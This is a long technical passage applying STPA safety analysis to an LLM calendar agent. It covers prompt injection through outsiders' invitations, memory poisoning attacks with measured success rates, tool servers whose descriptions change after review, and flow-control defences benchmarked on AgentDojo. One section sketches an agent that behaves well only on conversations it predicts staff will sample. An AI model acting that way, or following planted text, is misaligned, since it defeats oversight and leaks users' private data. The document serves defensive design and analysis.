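Nobody has a dependable way to show that the model ignored the invitation, and *Kairos* describes tracking individual values through a language model as an open problem. The cautious rule therefore assumes that every input may have influenced every output, which can seem too harsh because the model may have ignored some inputs. The rule also leads to what *Confuse the Model, Control the Flow (2026)* calls "label creep". In a long session, nearly everything ends up labeled untrusted and private, and a gate that relies on the labels will block useful work. The cautious rule is still the right starting point for a hazard analysis because it shows the worst state that a session can reach, and the analyst can then look for justified exceptions.

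### Resetting the context and releasing data

Resetting the context discards the old text, so the harness calculates a new label from the new context. If the new context contains only the user's request and in-house events, the integrity returns to 1 and the session returns to T0. If the harness carries over a summary of the old conversation, the summary keeps the old label.

Traces of the old session can also survive outside the context. Suppose that in T1 the agent copies part of an outsider's text into the description of an in-house meeting. The next call to `list_events` would return that text as in-house data with integrity 1, so the calendar would have acted as an unintended memory. Costa and colleagues avoid this in their model by labelling both the tool's reply and the stored data that the tool changes. Leaving T2 requires disconnecting the server as well as a reset. Even then, the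 operator keeps whatever the agent has already sent.

A deliberate release makes an exception to a label's restrictions. Security engineers call it *declassification* when somebody permits a wider audience for confidential data, and *endorsement* when somebody accepts untrusted data as good enough for a particular use. In the scheme of Kravchenko and colleagues, an authority outside the model can approve one exact call, and the context keeps its label afterwards. For example, the user could release the words "our meeting has moved to three o'clock" to Bob, but the next email would need its own approval. This would resolve the conflict between H-1 and H-2, provided the user sees the recipient and the full text.

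Whoever or whatever approves a release must also be beyond the attacker's influence. In T1, the suggestion to share something may come from the outsider's invitation, so the model can't be the one to approve the release.

### A note that outlives its session

Changes in trust are hardest to record when an agent has memory, because a later session may no longer treat content from an untrusted source as untrusted. Suppose the calendar agent keeps notes between sessions, which the published version does not. On Monday it reads a supplier's invitation whose description asks for news of every project meeting, and it stores the note "Copy the supplier's coordinator on changes to project meetings." A week later the user asks it to move an internal project meeting. The calendar now holds only in-house events, but the agent reads its notes before it starts.

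| | If the note has no label | If the note keeps its label |
|---|---|---|
| Monday, when the agent writes the note | The context has integrity min(2, 1, 0) = 0, but nobody records it | The note takes the context's integrity, 0 |
| A week later, when the agent reads the note | The harness treats the note as in-house data: min(2, 1, 1) = 1 | min(2, 1, 0) = 0 |
| Apparent state | T0 | T1 |

Without the label, every controller has a wrong process model. The user sees an ordinary session, the gate applies the rules for T0, and the supplier receives details of an internal meeting. The agent may trust the note more than it trusted the invitation. Das, Beurer-Kellner and colleagues (2026) point out in *Trojan Hippo Bench* that memory systems often insert stored text into the system prompt, the part of the context that models learn to trust most. A stranger's sentence can therefore be stored at trust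 level 0 and appear to be at level 2 when it is retrieved.

Das and colleagues measured how well such an attack works on a simulated email assistant. The attacker sent one email, which the assistant read and stored. The assistant then completed 100 harmless sessions before the user mentioned something sensitive, such as their health or taxes. Across four memory designs, the assistant sent the user's information to the attacker in 80% to 100% of runs with Gemini 3.1 Pro and in 15% to 85% with GPT-5-mini. The researchers improved each email with an automated search, so these figures apply to a determined attacker. The success rate did not steadily decline as the number of harmless sessions grew, so a note's age is not a reason to trust it.

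They also tested a policy with four rules:

- A session becomes untrusted when the agent reads outside text or an untrusted note.
- It stays untrusted until it ends.
- Every note takes the label of the session in which the agent writes it.
- An untrusted session can't send anything out.

This policy provably stops the attack, because the planted note can do harm only if a session reads it, reading it makes the session untrusted, and an untrusted session can't send. The attack failed in every test. But the assistant could no longer read the inbox and then send a reply in the same session. With Gemini 3.1 Pro and one common type of memory, the average success rate on ordinary tasks fell from 99% to 71%. Under the same rules, a calendar agent that had read an outsider's invitation could not tell attendees about a change unless a person stepped in.

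The proof assumes that every path into storage carries the label. Das and colleagues say the proof does not cover an agent that slips tainted content into a note labelled as clean. An analyst should therefore list every place where the agent can leave text for a later session, including edited events and saved copies of its state. The labels also need protection. *MemLineage (2026)* warns that anyone who can write to the memory store could relabel an entry if the label's integrity is not protected.

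Confidential information must also stay confidential after an agent stores it. *Ghost in the Agent (2026)* gives an example in which an agent stores a confidential revenue forecast and retrieves it three days later while drafting an operations report. If the calendar agent noted that the user has a weekly medical appointment, the note would have to remain private to the user in every later session.

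Labelling every note with the state of its whole session also marks some harmless notes as untrusted. If the user says "no meetings before ten" after the agent has read an invitation, the preference gets integrity 0. *AgentKernel (2026)* therefore labels each stored item according to the sources that support it. This makes memory far more useful, but an attacker who can obscure where a statement came from may get it a higher integrity label than it should have. The calendar agent could safely make an exception for the user's own words by copying them into memory without letting the model rewrite them.

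For other notes, a person can raise the trust label. In *PerMIT (2026)*, an untrusted note can be used as trusted text only after the system displays its exact words and the user confirms them. The system then makes a trusted copy and leaves the original untrusted. *Securing LLM-Agent Long-Term Memory Against Poisoning (2026)* requires at least two independent parties to support the change. User confirmation seems proportionate for a one-line calendar note, if confirmation requests are rare enough that the user still reads them.

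### When there are too many states to list

Three states are manageable, but the number can grow quickly. If *n* independent events may or may not have happened, there are 2ⁿ combinations, so ten optional tool servers alone would give 1,024. Leath and Huang describe threats to agents as combinatorial, and their scanner produced 204 recommendations for one moderately complex agent. *Sovereign Agentic Loops (2026)* makes a related objection to the approach of Doshi and colleagues, which is that rules derived from STPA require someone to list the hazards at design time. The paper's own system instead evaluates each proposed action against a policy and the live system state.

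A gate that evaluates the live state can calculate a minimum over a context that no analyst imagined, so analysts do not need to list every combination for the software. But someone still has to decide which facts the gate will examine. If the policy does not include who operates a tool server, evaluating it more often will not reveal that the operator has changed. The list of events supplies those facts, so the two approaches are more complementary than the objection suggests.

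Analysts can also keep the list short by treating two situations as one trust state if the company would allow, hold and block the same calls in both. Reading ten outsiders' invitations leads to the same state as reading one. It also doesn't matter whether the system reads an invitation before or after connecting the room-booking server, since both orders end with integrity 0 and the same recipients. A second outside server would need a new state only if the company wanted to send it different data or allow different calls while it was connected.

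One well-known grouping sorts sessions by whether they can read private data, have seen untrusted content, and can send information out. A post by Model Context Protocol (2026) discusses a proposal that tools declare which of these properties apply to them, so that software can prevent all three from occurring together. Schneider recommends the same test. The test reduces any number of servers and documents to eight combinations, only one of which is forbidden. The calendar agent reaches that combination in T1, with private events, an outsider's text and `send_email` all available. The test finds dangerous sessions quickly, but it puts T1 and T2 in the same group, so an analyst who relied on it alone might write careful rules for email and overlook private details in a booking request.

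Grouping situations by what they permit works only while the set of actions stays the same. *MCPEvol-Bench (2026)* catalogues the ways tool servers change, including adding tools, removing them and altering their parameters. A new tool is a new action, so the analyst has to check whether situations that used to permit the same things still do. Rewording a tool's description calls for a smaller check, because it changes the text that influences the model but not the set of actions.

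The alternative is to give the agent less to do. Doshi and colleagues favour agents with one narrow task, because it is hard to state precise safety requirements for an agent that may do anything. Limiting each session to one outside server at a time would reduce the 1,024 possible combinations of ten servers to 11, including no server. Users would lose the convenience of combining services, which is often why they wanted an agent.

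A narrower task can even remove a state. Costa and colleagues observe that a yes-or-no answer, or a choice from a fixed list, has little room for a planted instruction. If `list_events` returned only the start and end times of outsiders' events, the calendar agent could still find most conflicts without reading text written by outsiders, and T1 would hardly ever arise. But the agent couldn't tell the user what the conflicting event was.

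## Finding unsafe control actions and missing feedback

A list of trust states shows who can influence the calendar agent at a given moment, but not which actions would then be dangerous. In the third step of STPA, the analyst takes each control action in the control structure and looks for circumstances in which it would lead to a hazard. A control action in such circumstances is an *unsafe control action*. Leveson and Thomas distinguish four ways in which a control action can be unsafe:

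1. The controller does not give it.
2. The controller gives it.
3. The controller gives it too early, too late or out of order.
4. The controller stops it too soon or keeps it up too long.

An airliner's automatic brake can go wrong in all four ways. It can fail to brake after landing, brake during take-off, start braking too late after touchdown, or release the brakes before the aircraft has slowed to taxiing speed. The fourth way, wrong duration, applies only to actions that last for some time.

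Leveson and Thomas state that no fifth way exists, but an action the controller gives can be unsafe for several reasons. Sometimes any version of the action would be wrong, and sometimes only its amount or direction is wrong. For an email, the amount is how much information it contains. A notice with too much detail can lead to H-1, and one that leaves out the new time leads to H-2.

### The five parts of an entry

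"The agent sends a dangerous email" is too vague to act on. A well-written entry names the controller, the type of unsafe action, the control action itself, the context that makes it unsafe, and the hazard it can lead to. The medical appointment gives the following entry, UCA-1:

| Part | In UCA-1 |
|---|---|
| Controller | The agent |
| Type | Gives |
| Control action | `send_email` |
| Context | When the text contains private details of an event that the recipient does not attend |
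| Hazard | H-1 |

Context is the part beginners most often get wrong. Each entry has to state the condition that makes the command unsafe, because engineers would never build in a command that was always unsafe. One common mistake is to write the outcome instead, as in "the agent sends an email that embarrasses the user", which gives a designer nothing to check beforehand. Another is to write what the controller believes, as in "the agent sends an email because it thinks Bob may see the appointment". That belief is a cause, which belongs in the fourth step, and software can't check it the way it can check who attends an event.

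An entry stays in the table even if a safeguard already exists. The user might catch a bad email on the approval screen, but analysts using STPA assume the worst case, in which the user approves the email without reading it.

Each unsafe control action can be restated as a constraint on the controller that rules it out. Doshi and colleagues derived two such requirements for the calendar agent. Its emails may contain only essential event details unless the user explicitly authorises more, and it must promptly notify all other attendees of a change. The word "promptly" does not set a time limit, which H-2 also lacks.

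### The table for the calendar agent

UCA-1 to UCA-4 are the entries that matter most here, and the others show what a systematic search adds.

| Control action | Not given | Given | Too early, too late or out of order | Stopped too soon or kept up too long |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| `send_email` (agent) | UCA-2: The agent does not notify an attendee after changing an event [H-2] | UCA-1: The agent sends private details of an event to someone who does not attend it [H-1]. UCA-5: The agent sends a notice that omits the new time [H-2] | UCA-6: The agent sends the notice after the agreed time limit [H-2] | Not applicable, because sending is a single act |
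| `update_event` (agent) | UCA-7: The agent does not change an event after telling attendees its new time [H-2] | UCA-3: In T1, the agent changes an event when only an outsider's text has asked for the change [H-3] | UCA-8: The agent changes an event after an attendee has already moved it and told the others [H-2] | Not applicable, because the change is a single act |
| Connect or disconnect a tool server (user) | None found, because the user can book rooms by hand | UCA-9: The user connects the server when the context holds private details that its operator may not see [H-1] | UCA-10: The user connects the server before anyone has reviewed its tools [H-3] | UCA-4: In T2, the user leaves the server connected after a tool description has changed and nobody has reviewed the change [H-3]. UCA-11: The user disconnects the server after a meeting has moved but before attendees can learn its new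 room [H-2] |

The table has no entry for moving the wrong meeting by mistake because the example omits the hazard this would lead to. Leveson and Thomas treat an important unsafe action that matches no listed hazard as a sign that the list is incomplete, so a real analysis would have to add the missing hazard.

A fixed grid also makes it harder to skip a question. The tool in *Who Analyses the Analyser?* uses ordinary code to create a cell for every combination of controller, control action and type, and the language model only fills in the cells. The model can still write a poor entry, but it can't leave out a cell. Someone must then check each "not applicable". In the coding-agent study by Carlucci and colleagues, the duration column is empty for all seven control actions, including changes to the agent's permissions. Permissions do last over time, but the study records the danger under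 "not given", as a failure to change permissions that exceed the task. Either column is fine as long as the analyst considers at least one of them.

### Changing a trust boundary as a control action

The last row of the table differs from the other two because connecting a server determines who can receive data and whose text the agent reads in every later call, but doesn't itself send or change anything. An analyst who listed only tool calls would examine each booking request but never ask whether the server should still be connected. An analyst who treats the connection as one continuous action, which begins when the user connects the server and ends when the user disconnects it, will also ask how long it should last.

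An analyst looking for dangerous commands is more likely to miss the move from T0 to T1, because the call to `list_events` that causes it only reads data. The call needs its own row, with an entry such as "the agent reads outsiders' descriptions when the task needs only the times of their events" [H-3].

The opposite action, resetting the context, can return the session to T0, but the control structure assigns it to nobody. The user can disconnect a server and the administrator can ban one, but neither is responsible for clearing a stranger's text from the context. In ordinary use, the boundary therefore widens without anyone deciding that it should, and it narrows only if someone happens to start a new session. The analyst should add the reset to the control structure, assign it to the harness or the user, and work through the four types of unsafe control action for it too. For example,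 a reset in the middle of a change could erase the agent's record of whom it still has to notify.

### From an unsafe action to missing feedback

Pilots using a flight simulator at the University of Graz kept breaking its rudder pedals, although the same pedals lasted in real aircraft. Leveson and Thomas report an explanation from Ioana Koglbauer, who works at the university: a real aircraft dips its nose slightly as it stops, but the simulator's software left this out, so the pilots braked harder and longer than necessary. The best fix was to give the pilots the missing feedback, because stronger pedals or better training would have treated only the symptom.

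In the fourth step of STPA, the analyst looks for explanations of this kind. For each unsafe control action, the analyst works out what the controller must have believed and why its feedback allowed that belief. The feedback may have been wrong, late or absent, or the controller may have misread it. A scenario that stops at "the agent did not know" is unfinished because it doesn't explain why. In one example, Leveson and Thomas first write only that the touchdown signal does not reach the braking unit, and note that the reason is missing. They then give several reasons, including wheels that slide on a wet runway and a filter that delays the speed signal. To cover security, the analyst also asks how an attacker could produce the same false belief.

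UCA-2, the missing notice, might occur as follows. The user agrees to move the meeting with Bob to three o'clock, and the agent calls `update_event`. The calendar service is slow, so the harness times out after 30 seconds and returns an error. Five seconds later the service moves the meeting to three, but everything in the agent's context still indicates noon. The agent tells the user that the move failed and sends no email. Bob arrives at noon, but the user has gone to the clinic.

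The confirmation was late, and the harness reported the delay as a failure. Heavy traffic could have slowed the service, or an outsider could have flooded the calendar with invitations. A stricter instruction to notify attendees would not have helped, because as far as the agent could tell, there was no change to report. The design lacks a feedback path after a timeout. If the harness read the event again before reporting an error, the agent would learn the actual time and could send the notice.

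### A server that changed after its review

UCA-4 needs a longer scenario because several feedback paths have to fail together. Suppose that in June the administrator reads the room-booking server's tool descriptions and permits it, and the user connects it. In September the operator publishes a new version, changing the booking tool's description to request the meeting's title and purpose so that the server can suggest a suitable room. The agent follows the new description and sends both. The operator's text has determined what the agent sends [H-3], and if the title is private, the operator receives it [H-1]. The operator may have meant well, but somebody who had bought or hijacked the server could write the same description. The user and the administrator still believe they are using the server they approved.

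A notice from the server could have corrected them, but the current specification from Model Context Protocol (2026) forbids a server to send any kind of notice that the client, the user's software, has not requested. A client that never asked for notices about changed tools gets none, even though every component has followed the specification.

The client could also fetch the list of tools again. The July 2026 revision of the Model Context Protocol requires the server to specify how long its list stays fresh, and a client may reuse its stored copy until then. The server therefore controls how long feedback about itself can be delayed. If it specifies one day, a client that relies on its stored copy can be up to a day behind.

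A fresh list helps only if somebody compares it with the old one. In *SchemaCaps*, Ameur, Bouzefrane and Banerjee (2026) surveyed eight MCP clients and scanners and found none that asks for approval again when a tool begins to accept wider inputs, though they could not determine this for two of the eight. They also examined 604 releases of 39 public servers. In 580 cases a tool's inputs changed but all old calls still worked, and 412 of those changes let the agent pass something it previously could not. At least 76 of them added or widened an input that affects what the tool acts on, where data goes or how the action runs. In one release of the Desktop Commander server, for example, the agent gained the ability to choose which shell would run its commands. Most of the 76 come from a few servers, so they show that such changes happen but are weak evidence of how often.

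Checking the version number can't replace this comparison, because a tool can change while its version number stays the same, as seven tools did in *ProbeID*. The public registry can't replace it either because, as Kraishan notes, the registry doesn't keep versions of tool definitions.

To fix this, the client has to request change notices, compare each new description with the approved one, and show the difference to a named person. A user who receives too many approval requests will start approving them unread, and the feedback will again be missing in practice. In Ameur and colleagues' sample, asking again after every change to a tool's inputs or description would have produced 2,004 requests. Their own rule, which requires approval only when a change could give the agent new power, produced 645.

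### Correct commands with the wrong result

A hazard can also arise when the controller gives the right command, but the command has no effect and the controller, unaware of this, gives an unsafe command next. Leveson and Thomas describe a Tupolev airliner that landed in Moscow in 2012. Because the touchdown was soft and there was a crosswind, the switches that sense weight on the wheels did not activate, so the thrust reversers did not deploy. The pilots assumed the reversers had deployed as usual and raised the engine power to stop sooner. The aircraft accelerated and hit a highway embankment.

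Tool servers can produce the same pattern. According to *When Valid Tool Calls Change Meaning* (2026), if a request to create a repository gives only a name, version 1.4.0 of GitHub's tool server makes the repository private, but version 1.3.0 makes it public. If an operator returns to the older version after an agent has composed such a request, the request will make the code public. Both versions created a private repository when the request explicitly asked for one, so an agent should state any setting on which a hazard depends rather than rely on the default.

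Comparing tool descriptions will not always reveal that a tool's behavior has changed. One version of DBHub, a server for databases, changed data even in read-only mode, while a later version rejected the same call. *When Valid Tool Calls Change Meaning* lists this among the changes that a tool's description may not reflect. To detect such changes, the analyst has to look for feedback about the result, such as a read of the database, repository or room booking after the call.

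Disconnecting a server can fail in this way too. One cause that Carlucci and colleagues list is a stored credential that keeps working after someone changes the permissions. If the room-booking server holds a token for the user's calendar, the screen may show the server as disconnected while it can still read events. The user needs confirmation from the calendar service that the token no longer works.

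### Causes of lost control in each part of the loop

Barrett and colleagues offer a table of causes as prompts for the fourth step. Several of these causes have close counterparts in the calendar application.

| Part of the loop | Cause | In the calendar application |
|---|---|---|
| Decision rule | Nobody has set an adequate constraint | No rule covers what a booking request may contain |
| Decision rule | People depend on the system and are unwilling to restrict it | The administrator keeps a doubtful server because the whole office books rooms through it |
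| Decision rule | People relax a control because nothing has gone wrong yet | The administrator drops approval for emails after a quiet month |
| Process model | The controller overestimates what the AI can do | The administrator assumes that the model recognises private appointments by their titles |
| Process model | The AI changes after the controller has formed a view of it | The supplier replaces the model, and the administrator relies on tests of the old one |
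| Feedback | The AI provides inaccurate information about its behaviour | The log holds the agent's summary of each email and not the text it sent |
| Command path | A decision takes effect late | The administrator bans a server, but sessions already running continue to use it |

They tried the prompts on an invented case in which an intelligence agency uses an AI agent to flag bomb threats in chat messages. Staff check samples of flagged and unflagged conversations. In one scenario, the agent can predict which conversations they will sample and follows its instructions only in those. The staff receive accurate feedback about the sample and wrongly conclude that the agent also follows its instructions in the rest.

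In another scenario, the agent discovers better signs of a planned attack than the words the staff chose, and stops relying on those words. The staff notice and force it to use them again, which makes it more likely to miss a threat. Checking more samples would not help, because the samples measure whether the agent obeys, not whether it finds threats. An analyst should therefore ask what a feedback signal measures as well as whether it arrives.

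Nobody has tested these scenarios on a working system, and Barrett and colleagues describe their table as preliminary. The table is useful for suggesting ideas, but going through every row does not show that the list of causes is complete.

### The arithmetic of late feedback

Barrett and colleagues also point out that a human controller may simply be too slow for the AI. The analyst can estimate what happens in the meantime:

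actions before a stop = action rate × (detection time + decision time + stopping time)

Suppose that an agent makes 10 tool calls a minute, that somebody needs 3 minutes to decide and that the stop takes 2 minutes to work. These three figures are illustrative. For detection, Carlucci and colleagues use a delay of about 30 minutes before a person reviews a suspicious case, which comes from OpenAI's account of how it monitors its coding agents. The total is 35 minutes:

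10 × (30 + 3 + 2) = 350 calls

Halving the detection time would save 150 calls, compared with 15 for halving the decision time. By the same formula, if the company could tolerate only 20 calls after something goes wrong, the whole response would have to take no more than 2 minutes, or the agent would have to slow down to one call every 105 seconds if the response still took 35 minutes. Twenty agents making the same mistake at once would make 7,000 calls in 35 minutes.

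The calculation assumes that the 30 minutes start with the unsafe action. In the monitoring that Carlucci and colleagues describe, the 30 minutes start when the interaction ends. An agent that takes an unsafe action two hours before its session ends will make another 1,200 calls at the same rate, and a stop based on that review cannot prevent any of them. Some of the agents in their study work for a day at a time.

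The tolerable delay depends on the hazard. If the calendar agent fails to notify Bob, an alert within the hour may leave time to phone him. If it emails him details of a medical appointment, a single tool call has already caused the loss. Monitoring after the fact cannot prevent that, so the check has to happen before the email is sent.

### Responsibility and feedback in an AI company

The coding-agent study by Carlucci and colleagues covers a far larger control structure, that of a generic AI developer. They had no inside access, so they reconstructed the controls from published safety frameworks, risk reports, model descriptions and legislation.

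With STECA, they found about 50 problems of completeness or consistency in a model with 21 control relationships. The public record was fairly detailed about controls such as sandboxes, monitoring and code review, and much thinner about who is responsible for them. Four control actions had no named executor:

- keeping the agent's access policy up to date
- assessing catastrophic risk from internal use and writing the quarterly summaries
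- pausing, restricting or replacing a model when confidence in it drops
- reporting safety incidents to the regulator

California law gives companies 15 days to make such a report, or 24 hours if the threat is imminent, so it matters whether someone is responsible for making it.

The analysis found a similar gap one level up. The record describes mechanisms that enforce a list of permitted commands, access rules, security tests and sandbox limits, but it doesn't identify who writes these rules. Code reviewers look at one change at a time, so unless someone is responsible for the rules as a whole, nobody receives feedback on how far a series of small exceptions has loosened them.

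Carlucci and colleagues also report that a senior safety officer may allow a model to be used internally before its audit is complete, while no named person has the matching power to pull it back. According to their own table, however, the same officer can restrict the scope of deployment when making decisions about scaling, which weakens this finding somewhat. The clearer gap is that nobody is named to withdraw a model already in use. The calendar agent has a small version of the same problem, because a user can widen the trust boundary but nobody is assigned to reset the context.

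Their STPA includes an unsafe control action in which the safety team stops an agent only after it has produced harmful output. Two of the causes they list correspond to terms in the delay formula. The team may see the problem at once but need approval from several people, which lengthens the decision time, or the warning may wait in a queue, which lengthens the detection time. More monitoring would not help a team that is waiting for approval. They also list the possibility that each controller assumes another is handling the problem. This could easily happen with the room-booking server, which both the user and the administrator can remove.

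### Safeguards that weaken gradually

Carlucci and colleagues used FRAM to look for ways the controls could lose their effect without anyone breaking a rule. Over several months, staff grant exceptions to permissions, delete monitoring rules that have never caught anything, and keep the same review procedure while the agent produces more and more code. Each decision is reasonable by itself, but all of them respond to the same pressure to work faster. The safeguards therefore weaken together, and a problem that gets past one is more likely to get past the rest.

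A new model can suddenly cause a similar gap if the monitoring is still set up for the old one. Even careful reviewers may lose their independence, because they receive the agent's explanation along with its code, and after reading the explanation they tend to check whether the code matches it. The user of the calendar agent has the same problem if the approval screen opens with the agent's summary of an email.

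All of this comes from public documents, so a responsibility missing from the record may exist inside a company that has not disclosed it. In their FRAM analysis, Carlucci and colleagues could study only how companies say they work. They have not confirmed that safeguards are weakening anywhere, and they did not rank their findings because they had no data on frequency. Their analysis also does not cover agents that deliberately work around their controls.

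A company could use its own records to check whether its controls are gradually weakening, such as the number and age of permission exceptions, the time from an alert to an intervention, and the amount of code per reviewer. For the calendar agent, the administrator could track how long each server has been connected since its last review and how often the user rejects a draft email. A rejection rate that falls to zero may mean that the drafts have improved or that the user has stopped reading them, so the administrator would occasionally have to compare approved emails with the calendar.

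Someone has to look at these figures. Hong and colleagues added a monitoring dashboard while analysing their trail application, then realised that nothing in the design ensured that an operator would check it regularly or keep checking once the alerts became tiresome. The calendar agent's control structure has the same flaw, because the administrator receives logs of past sessions but has no duty to read them.

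## Turning the findings into limits enforced during operation

To stop a bad email before it goes out, a program has to check each of the calendar agent's tool calls against a rule that refers only to facts the program can look up at that moment. STPA produces constraints in ordinary language, so someone has to translate them into such rules, and the translation can lose part of the meaning.

### From a hazard to a rule that a machine can check

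Doshi and colleagues translate both of their requirements for the calendar agent. REQ1, on the content of notification emails, allows an event's time, location, title and description but no private information, such as personal reasons for the change, unless the user authorises it. REQ2 is the duty to notify attendees promptly. A program can't check "private" or "promptly", so each requirement gets a specification:

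- **SPEC1:** All details of an event are private to people who do not attend it, and anything derived from private information is at least as private. No `send_email` call may contain data that is private to its recipient. Users may explicitly confirm privacy labels.
- **SPEC2:** One `send_email` to every attendee must directly follow each call to `update_event`.

SPEC1 limits where data may flow, and SPEC2 fixes the order of tool calls. A program can enforce either with a lookup instead of a judgement. For SPEC1, it only has to check whether Bob is on the list of attendees, and doesn't have to infer that a medical appointment is sensitive.

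The specifications differ slightly from the requirements. If the user types "moved because of my clinic visit" into the description of the meeting with Bob, REQ1 forbids the agent to send that reason, but SPEC1 permits it because Bob attends the meeting. An agent that changes an event and then stalls for an hour has not yet broken SPEC2, which concerns only the order of calls. After a timeout, SPEC2 would also require emails about a change that may not have happened, so it should require notification only once the harness has confirmed the change.

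SPEC2 is harder to enforce than SPEC1 because a tool-call gate can block a call but can't make the model write an email. The gate can block every other call until the notices have gone out, but if the agent stops before sending them, the harness has to send a standard notice.

Neither specification covers H-3, so the calendar agent needs further rules for an outsider's instructions and for a tool server that has changed.

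| Unsafe control action | Rule for the gate | Facts the gate needs |
|---|---|---|
| UCA-1: private details go to a non-attendee [H-1] | Block `send_email` if any of its text comes from an event that the recipient does not attend, unless the user has released those words | The attendees of each event; the origin of each part of the text |
| UCA-2: an attendee hears nothing of a change [H-2] | After a confirmed change, allow only notices until every attendee has one | The stored event; the emails already sent |
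| UCA-3: an outsider's text prompts a change in T1 [H-3] | Hold `update_event` for the user if the context has integrity 0 | The label of the context |
| UCA-4: a changed server stays connected in T2 [H-3] | Block the server if its tool descriptions differ from the approved copy | The approved and current descriptions |

### Forbid, require, permit or ask

Doshi and colleagues sort rules into four tiers. A *blocklist* forbids a flow, such as private data going into `send_email`. A *mustlist* requires one, such as a notice to each attendee after a change. An *allowlist* lets a safe flow run without confirmation, and *confirmation* leaves an ambiguous or high-stakes action to the user. One email can fall under several tiers. For example, the user doesn't have to confirm that the first notice after a change is necessary, but the gate may still block the notice because of its contents.

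Developers can choose how strict a policy to enforce. The strictest one described forbids `send_email` after `list_events`, which makes SPEC2 impossible to satisfy because the agent has to read the calendar to find a conflict. Milder policies hide unrelated events before the agent writes the email, or let emails through if they follow an approved template. Developers can also have the system ask the user only about emails to people outside the company, but that would not have helped with the medical appointment, because the email went to colleagues.

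To apply these rules to an outside tool, the gate needs information about what the tool does. MCP has only a few optional annotations for this, so Doshi and colleagues propose that every server declare at least its capabilities (such as read-only or execute), the confidentiality of its data and how far its output can be trusted. The gate could then stop private data from reaching any tool labelled as writing to the outside, and ask the user when a label reads "unsure".

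The proposal's weak point is that it relies on tools being labeled correctly. If the operator of the room-booking server labels the booking tool as read-only, the rule about outside writing never applies. Doshi and colleagues expect companies to trust the labels on their own tools and to require certification, or a trusted vendor, for any others.

### What the Alloy model showed

Doshi and colleagues tested their rules in Alloy, a language for describing a system in logic so that software can search for cases that violate a property. Their model contains execution steps, tools, and messages labelled for confidentiality and integrity. A condition called `private_leak` is true whenever private data reaches an unauthorised tool. The Alloy Analyzer examines every possible sequence of steps up to a fixed length.

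Without any policies, the Analyzer quickly found sequences that leaked private data into an email. With the policies in force, it found none. It still found useful sequences, in which the agent creates an event, reschedules it and emails the participants. This matters because a policy that blocked everything would also prevent every leak.

The check shows that, for sequences up to the chosen length, the rules are consistent with each other and let the agent do its job. A longer sequence could still contain a leak. The model also assumes that every label is correct and that a user's confirmation counts as clearance, and either assumption could easily be wrong in a real system. The check used no language model or mail service, and the program to intercept real tool calls had not yet been built.

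### Information flow control in T0, T1 and T2

Information flow control tracks the labels on data and checks them before each tool call. Costa and colleagues use two basic policies. A consequential call may run only if no untrusted data influenced it, and a call that sends data may run only if every recipient is allowed to read that data.

Costa and colleagues avoid giving the whole context one strict label, which would block every email to Bob. Their system, FIDES, hides data from the model until it needs them. In T0, this would work as follows:

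1. `list_events` returns both events, and the harness labels each field. Only the user may read the appointment's title, while the user and Bob may both read the meeting's title.
2. The harness replaces any field that would worsen the context's label with a variable, so the model sees `#title_1` and `#title_2` in place of the titles.
3. The model proposes moving the second event to three o'clock. The user, whose screen shows the real titles, agrees.
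4. The model writes an email containing `#title_2` and the new time. The harness fills in the title, and the gate confirms that Bob may read it. An email containing `#title_1` would fail the same check.

This works only if the model has access to the times. SPEC1 makes every detail of the appointment private, including its time, and the meeting's new time is derived from the appointment's time. SPEC1, read literally, would therefore stop the agent from telling Bob when to come. To allow this, the company could decide that colleagues may see when the user is busy, or the gate could treat the user's "yes" as permission to release the new time.

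When an outsider's invitation arrives, the harness hides its description too, so the model has not read it and the session stays in T0. If the task depends on the description, the agent can pass the variable that holds it to a *quarantined model*, which has no tools and can answer only in a fixed form. If the agent reads the full text, the session enters T1 and the gate holds any calendar change for approval.

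Hiding the room-booking server's tool descriptions doesn't help in T2, because a model must read them to use the tools. Every change would then need approval, unless the administrator reviews and endorses the exact descriptions.

| State | Proposed call | What the labels show | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| T0 | Email Bob the meeting's title and new time | Bob may read both | Runs |
| T0 | Email Bob the appointment's title | Only the user may read it | Blocked unless the user releases it |
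| T1 | Change an event after the model has read an outsider's description | Integrity 0 | Waits for approval |
| T2, descriptions endorsed | Send the server a time and a number of people | The operator may read both | Runs |
| T2, descriptions endorsed | Send the server the meeting's title | The operator may not read it | Blocked |

The guarantee covers the data a call carries, but not what someone can infer from the call happening. If the agent moves Bob's meeting every second Tuesday, he may guess that the user has a regular appointment. Kravchenko and colleagues also describe a tool that reads a confidential ledger and emails it in one call. Before the call, the context contains nothing confidential, so a gate that checks only the context would let it run. Their system, APPA, also counts the data the tool has declared it will read.

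### What flow control costs in completed tasks

A simpler approach is to fix the agent's plan before it reads anything untrusted. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues, 2025) describes six designs meant to stop untrusted input from triggering consequential actions. In one, an assistant asked to send today's schedule to the user's boss commits in advance to reading the calendar and then writing to the boss's address. An instruction planted in the calendar can still change the body of the email, but not the recipient. In another, a quarantined model handles the untrusted text so that the planning model never sees it. The paper includes ten case studies but no measurements of the designs.

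In CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues presented in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (2025), the model writes a short program that calls the tools and passes untrusted text to models without tools. The program fixes the steps, but planted text can still alter the content that passes through them. *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) compares CaMeL with an agent built on a formally verified interpreter and reports holes in CaMeL's defences, so a design with strict rules still needs checking.

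Costa and colleagues measured FIDES on AgentDojo, a benchmark with 97 ordinary tasks and 36 attacks in four simulated workplaces. The figures below are for GPT-4o. Attack counts exclude cases the researchers judged harmless or wrongly scored, and completion rates come from runs without an attack.

| Agent | Successful attacks | Office tasks | Travel | Banking | Slack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic, no policy checks | 152 | 75.0% | 70.0% | 98.8% | 93.3% |
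| Basic, with policy checks | 0 | 37.0% | 73.0% | 37.5% | 20.0% |
| FIDES, no policy checks | 21 | 63.5% | 50.0% | 65.0% | 63.8% |
| FIDES, with policy checks | 0 | 59.0% | 41.0% | 52.5% | 47.6% |

The policy checks stopped the attacks, and hiding data recovered part of the lost work in every area except travel. Some of the remaining loss is intentional, because many banking tasks ask the agent to read a file and follow its instructions, which the policy forbids. However, the labels were unusually good because Costa and colleagues marked a field as untrusted if any attack in the benchmark used it, and a company can't know in advance which fields attackers will use.

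Flow control can also add little protection while preventing many tasks from being completed if another defence already works. In *SPA* (2026), at most 0.4% of AgentDojo attacks succeeded against an agent that plans before it reads untrusted data. Adding flow control stopped the four attacks that had still succeeded in 949 runs, but reduced task completion from 53.0% to 29.0%. Most of the additional failures occurred because the rules forbade passing untrusted output to a more trusted tool.

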